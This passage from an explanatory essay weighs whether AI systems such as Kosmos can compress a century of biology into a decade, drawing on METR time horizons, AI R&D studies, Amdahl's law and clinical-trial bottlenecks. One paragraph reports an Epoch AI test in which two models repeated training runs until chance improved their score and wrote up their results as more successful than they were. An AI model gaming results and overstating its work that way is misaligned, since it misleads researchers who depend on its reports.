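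METR also agrees that horizons depend on the kind of task. In a note on the measure's limits, a main author on METR's original study wrote that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. Horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. AI doing unusually long tasks in one field is therefore compatible with METR's results.

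If the six-month figure were a time horizon, it would be hard to reconcile with METR's measurements. It is more than 450 times GPT-5's horizon, a gap of almost nine doublings. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every six or seven months. Even at a faster pace of one every four months, AI would need about three years to close the gap, so Kosmos would have been years ahead of the ordinary language models it runs on.

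But many short tasks do not add up to one long task. On its website, METR describes solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could easily divide the problems among themselves. The same goes for searching a huge body of text for a few relevant passages. Much of a Kosmos run fits this description. The 4.1-month tally consists entirely of 15-minute readings and two-hour analyses, which Kosmos spreads across parallel agents.

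Edison could fairly reply that the tasks are not all independent. Each cycle builds on the last, and the flippase finding came from a chain of steps where one result led to the next question. That chain is the part of Kosmos's work most like a long task in METR's sense, but it is much shorter than six months. If every cycle contained a two-hour analysis that had to wait for the previous cycle, 20 cycles would take 40 hours, or one working week. Even a week would have been impressive in 2025. But Edison would have to show that Kosmos succeeds about half the time on a fixed set of such problems to call this a time horizon, and it has only described seven successes.

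A lone scientist might still need months to do what Kosmos does in parallel, so Kosmos could save labour even if it does not have a months-long time horizon. The METR note warns against converting a time horizon into a research speed-up. That would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves. The note also calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most human projects of that length involve collaboration, while METR's tasks are self-contained.

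### Evidence from AI research itself

Forecasters of an intelligence explosion care about time horizons because such an explosion depends on AI taking over the work of improving AI, and much of that work is long projects in software and machine learning. METR chose its tasks partly for this reason. David Rein of METR said on the AXRP podcast that some of the catastrophic risks METR worries about most depend on what AI can do in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. Small differences in the trend can change a forecast greatly. According to the METR note, changing one assumption about how horizons will grow moves the first "Automated Coder" in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050.

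Kosmos is only indirect evidence about AI's ability to do AI research. It analyses scientific data, and does not train models or improve its own next version. Rodriques and Hinks expect that it will need better language models to avoid unproductive lines of inquiry. Some of its skills, such as choosing the next analysis from earlier results, would be useful in AI research, but in 2026 there were several direct measurements of AI doing that research.

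The report that most influenced forecasters was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a METR team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The twofold estimate is shaky because, as Lorica explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

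Forecasters still took METR's estimate seriously. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project cited it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when they moved their forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

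OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows that agents still cannot do many research tasks alone. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing complex code for running models. OpenAI concluded that people were still central to AI development.

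A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of a few hours on OpenAI's real work. By May 2026, METR was warning that its test suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because models had become too good at its tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at an 80% success rate and finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The comparison is rough, because the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways. Even so, it suggests that METR's figures overstate AI's abilities, contrary to Rodriques and Hinks, who thought the figures understated them.

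Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a research discovery from start to finish. It gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU hours each to invent a method for improving a trained model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more successful than they were. Researchers therefore had to check everything, as they do with Kosmos.

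Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's position became less clear in late November, when The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its senior leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

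These results conflict less than they seem to. METR estimated how fast Anthropic's people and AI systems improve models together, while OpenAI and Epoch AI tested what agents could finish alone. A company could double its pace with agents that fail half their assignments, as long as its staff can spot failures quickly and assign the right tasks. Google DeepMind's October report is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate, though Google DeepMind and Anthropic may differ in both how they use AI and how they measure progress.

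Kosmos's statements about data analysis were right much more often than its interpretations. Models show a similar weakness in AI research, although the Kosmos results are not evidence of how fast that research is moving. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check but did worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

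## Can biology advance a century in a decade if experiments and trials stay slow?

Even if Kosmos saves a scientist months of reading and analysis, most of the time in most biology projects goes to other work. Ran Blekhman bases his case against rapid acceleration on this point in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, written a few weeks after *Nature* published the Robin paper. He starts from Robin and Kosmos and does not dispute what they did, but he argues that searching the literature, generating hypotheses and analysing data rarely determine how fast research moves.

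Blekhman thinks AI currently improves almost none of the steps that slow biology research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award, and most proposals fail at first. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and researchers learn nothing from some disease models until the animals have aged. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years. Approvals for human, animal and pathogen research take months, as do the contracts universities need before sharing data or materials. Researchers have to repeat failed experiments, and peer review can add years at the end.

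The "yet" in his title comes from economics. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains arrived in the late 1990s, but only after firms reorganised their work around computers. Blekhman expects the same of science, and thinks funding a proposal within four weeks would help a project far more than analysing its data ten times faster.

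### Amdahl's law and what it leaves out

Blekhman's reasoning rests on Amdahl's law, which gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI makes a share *p* of it *s* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, while the accelerated part shrinks to *p*/*s*, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Blekhman supposes that reading and generating hypotheses take 5% of a project's time and that AI does them 100 times faster. The project then takes 0.95 + 0.0005 = 0.9505 of its original time, a speed-up of about 1.05 times. A five-year project would finish three months early. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to accelerate work that takes up at least 90% of the project's time, even if it did that work instantly.

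| Share of time accelerated | Speed-up if that share goes 100 times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 16.8 | 20 |

Blekhman assumed the 5% rather than measured it, and the real share varies a lot. In Hard Fork's podcast interview *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), Rodriques recalled spending six months of his doctorate at a desk, analysing one large dataset and reading papers. He said Kosmos is meant for this kind of work. Six months is 10% of a five-year doctorate, so removing that time entirely would make the doctorate 1.11 times as fast. For a computational biologist who works only with existing data, the share could be close to 100%.

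Amdahl's law also describes how long one fixed project takes, whereas the compressed century is about how much biology as a whole produces. A laboratory that runs ten five-year projects at once still waits five years, but then has ten results instead of one. AI could make it easier to run many projects at once by supplying ideas and analysis, though somebody still has to pay for the extra bench space, animals and patients.

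AI could also raise output by helping people choose better experiments. About 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). If 100 drugs entered trials each year and AI helped companies choose so well that 20 passed instead of 10, patients would get twice as many new medicines. Trials would be no shorter, so Amdahl's law would show no speed-up. But starting from a 10% pass rate, better choices alone can multiply the number of new drugs by at most ten, which would require every drug to work.

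Finally, a determined company can shorten some of the delays on Blekhman's list, at least in early drug testing. He describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says its laboratory can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules does AI drug design, and much of the speed came from an in-house animal facility, experimental protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI was not the bottleneck, which seems right.

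### Automating the laboratory

General-purpose automation is harder, because much of what matters in an experiment never gets written down. *AI for Science*, a 2023 essay in the newsletter Codon, describes two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, that took a year to work out why identical protocols gave them different results. Companies that rent out robotic laboratories had struggled to attract academics, partly because messy methods are difficult to turn into reliable code.

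Rodriques has made the same point from experience. *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), by Niko McCarty, quotes him describing a project that failed because a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket interfered with an enzyme. His laboratory took six months to find the cause. He concluded that people would stay heavily involved until a robot could pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

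In his essay responding to Amodei, McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical, not computational. Putting a new piece of DNA into cells takes up to a week because it involves several steps that each take between a few hours and a day. Human cells divide about once a day. Biologists cannot reliably predict even whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, so they have to test it.

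McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides every 20 minutes, with a bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. He also suggests looking for cheaper ways to make DNA, whose price fell 200-fold over 25 years but stopped falling around 2020. Above all, he wants instruments that follow a living cell over time, because most current methods give only a snapshot. He believes people could solve these problems without AI, though probably more slowly.

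Amodei would count many such tools among the major discoveries that drive biology. But McCarty wants better tools first, so that AI will have good enough data to learn from, while Amodei expects AI to invent them. Both could happen at once, but if McCarty is right about the data, the early years of a compressed century would be slow.

### Choosing drugs and testing them

In *AI After Drug Development*, Abhishaike Mahajan says drug developers rarely lack interesting ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive. Mahajan works for Noetik, a startup that uses AI to predict which cancer patients will respond to a drug, so he has a stake in this view. He would count it a success to cut the failure rate of cancer drugs from 95% to 70%. That would raise the success rate sixfold, from 5% to 30%, and make it economical for companies to try many more drugs. He concedes that it is "not obviously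 true" that any of this work has produced useful results yet.

Amodei was more optimistic when he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year as AI designs better drugs. Teslo, who co-founded a project to increase the number and speed of clinical trials, replies that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its duration. A better drug does not make it quicker to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, and it still takes years to see whether a drug has helped patients with a chronic disease.

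Osteoporosis is her best example, but it doesn't fit the illustration above well. Researchers have an unusually good animal model of the disease, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of late-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two drug candidates remain in late-stage development. Fractures are infrequent, so a trial has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Doubling the pass rate doubles the number of medicines only if companies keep starting as many trials, and they have not done so in osteoporosis.

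Mahajan's hope and Teslo's warning can both be right, because diseases differ in how fast a treatment shows its effect. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that regulators accept early signs of benefit, such as a biological marker, in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers also attracted 112% more private research investment. If AI improves drugs while trials stay slow, she expects investment to go to diseases where treatments show results quickly, and fields like ageing to fall behind.

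Wider use of such markers could shorten trials for diseases that progress slowly, and AI could help find the markers. But qualifying bone density as a marker for osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque regulatory process, not a lack of scientific ability. She points to Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

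The history of sequencing and drug development gives some reason to doubt that faster discovery will be enough. McCarty notes that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Over roughly the same period, drug development followed Eroom's law, under which the inflation-adjusted cost of bringing a new drug to market doubles every nine years, a trend that Asimov Press says has held since the 1950s. At that rate, the cost of a new drug would have more than quadrupled while sequencing became over 100,000 times cheaper.

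### Why Amodei still expects a tenfold gain

Amodei concedes most of the sceptics' facts. In his essay, he writes that cells and animals "run at a fixed speed", that human experiments often take years, and that a major project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that intelligence cannot reduce. He also lists missing data, the complexity of living systems, and legal and social constraints. He agrees with Blekhman and Teslo that bureaucracy delays trials unnecessarily.

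His tenfold estimate rests on his view that a few discoveries drive most progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long experiments. He also thinks that many of these discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them in parallel. And he expects the other constraints to loosen as AI finds ways to learn from cells what now requires live animals, or helps improve the trial system.

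In another remark, which Lockwood singles out in his notes on the essay, Amodei doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year but is open to 1,000 years of it in 5 to 10. A thousand years in ten is the same average rate as a hundred in one, so his doubt is about how soon the first results could arrive. His forecast therefore depends on running a great many projects at once, and Amdahl's law applied to a single project does not refute it.

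Amodei's argument is weaker on the step from discoveries to medicine. He says that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, but a treatment still has to pass its trials. If the last stage of testing takes five years, as it can in osteoporosis, a decade has room for two such trials in a row. A century of ordinary medicine would include many more rounds, each informed by the one before. AI would have to make up for the missing rounds by testing more treatments at once, choosing them better, or finding reliable early markers of whether they work. The forecast is easier to believe for research tools and for diseases that respond quickly to treatment than for ageing.

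A more extreme view is that a superintelligence would need few experiments because it could work out most answers from existing data. Two examples give this view some support. CRISPR's usefulness went unrecognised for decades, and Robin found its drug candidate by connecting published facts. Amodei nevertheless rejects the idea that superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem almost immediately. He argues that the data are sometimes missing, as in particle physics, where ingenious people have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

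Needing fewer experiments would also save less time than it seems, because the ones that remain may be the slowest. A superintelligence might need only one trial to confirm that a drug stops ageing, but that trial would still have to run long enough to show whether the participants aged.

### How far Rodriques agrees with the sceptics

Rodriques accepts more of this than his company's marketing suggests. His 2022 essay *Why is progress in biology so slow?*, which the blog post *Language Models and future progress in biology* (2022) quotes at length, predicted that language models would soon be able to summarise all of biology for any laboratory. But he warned that much of the literature is wrong or leaves out crucial details. Researchers might report that a method works on two cell receptors and not mention 20 others on which it failed. He wrote that you usually have to work on a technique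 for six months to learn its limits. He therefore expected AI to be better at suggesting experiments and interpreting results than at drawing conclusions from papers, at least until laboratories were fully automated.

Three years later, he told Hard Fork that clinical trials are the ultimate bottleneck in medicine. He said researchers can cure an "astronomical" number of diseases in mice, where experiments are easy to run. To test a drug in people, a company has to make large amounts of it at high purity, build relationships with doctors, find enough willing patients, and wait for the results. He said this would be slow even without regulation. He also did not expect a future model to simply tell people how to cure Alzheimer's, "even with infinite intelligence", because he thinks the necessary knowledge does not exist yet.

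When the hosts asked about AI leaders who predict cures for all or most diseases within a decade or two, Rodriques said "a decade is crazy". If someone had a drug today that completely stopped ageing, he said, nobody would know for about ten years. He thought a huge leap forward in 30 years was very plausible, though it might not bring a cure for everything. This only partly conflicts with Amodei's prediction, because his 5 to 10 years begin when powerful AI arrives. If that takes another ten years, the two timetables are fairly close.

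Rodriques disagrees with the sceptics about what AI can do for trials. Companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials, and he thinks it absurd to suppose that they plan every one as well as the existing data allow. If Kosmos could improve even a few of those plans, it would be worth far more than the scientists' time it saves. He also volunteered that he could be wrong if biological markers replaced full trials. That change is close to the reform Teslo wants, and it depends at least as much on regulators as on AI.

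### More papers or more progress?

*Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) raises a different objection, that AI might speed up the production of research while slowing progress. Annual output of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet progress was constant or slowing by the measures Kapoor and Narayanan review. For example, the share of Nobel-winning discoveries that came from papers less than 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. They admit that every such measure has flaws. The Nobel share, for instance, could have fallen simply because committees now take longer to recognise great work.

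Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the sheer number of papers may be part of what slows scientific progress. Scientists can read only so much, so they concentrate on work that is already well known, and new ideas struggle to get attention. Universities also reward people for publishing often. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI tools that increase output to extra lanes on a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They also worry about errors, having found mistakes in the use of machine learning that affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. Another concern is that scientists will get answers without coming to understand their subject.

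A reader of *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a post that shares the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that the essay concerns AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the leaders it criticises are talking about future AI that they expect to be very different. This is fair, and the essay cannot refute a forecast about much stronger systems. But better models would not by themselves stop universities from counting papers or give people more time to read. They might help with errors, and Kapoor and Narayanan urge developers to build tools that check scientific code.

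Later research partly supports their concern. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a finding by Evans and his co-authors that scientists who use AI write more papers and earn more citations, but AI-assisted research covers a narrower set of questions. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause.

### Recent evidence

Even Google DeepMind, which has an interest in promoting AI in science, sees testing as a bottleneck. Its *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes experimental validation as expensive and time-consuming, and says scientists are unlikely to test an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect a finding.

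If AI produces ideas faster than laboratories can test them, untested ideas will pile up. A growing backlog wouldn't by itself mean science is stuck, since laboratories could still be testing more ideas than ever.

But how well AI ranks the queue matters more as the queue grows. A reader of Blekhman's essay suggests in a comment that a laboratory could test two or three lower-ranked candidates alongside the AI's top ones, and repeat this over several screens. If the top candidates succeeded no more often than the others, the ranking would add nothing, however well it matched expert opinion.

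A laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden comes closer to automating the whole cycle. Researchers there equipped Eve, an older robot scientist built for drug discovery, with large language models, automated reasoning and existing knowledge about brewer's yeast. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), a university news article, reports that the system identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its understanding, with little human intervention. In Amdahl's terms, it increases the share of research that AI can accelerate. But yeast is a single-celled organism that biologists already know well, and Wik gives no figure for how much faster the work went. Ross King, the study's senior author, still wants people to set priorities, interpret the wider significance of results and oversee the ethics.

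Edison, meanwhile, is moving towards the slow stages of drug development. In June 2026 it partnered with the investment firm Population Health Partners to start biotech companies focused on diseases that affect very large numbers of people. Kosmos could help these companies choose what to develop. But many common diseases are chronic, and their treatments may need the same kind of long, expensive trials that have driven investors away from osteoporosis.
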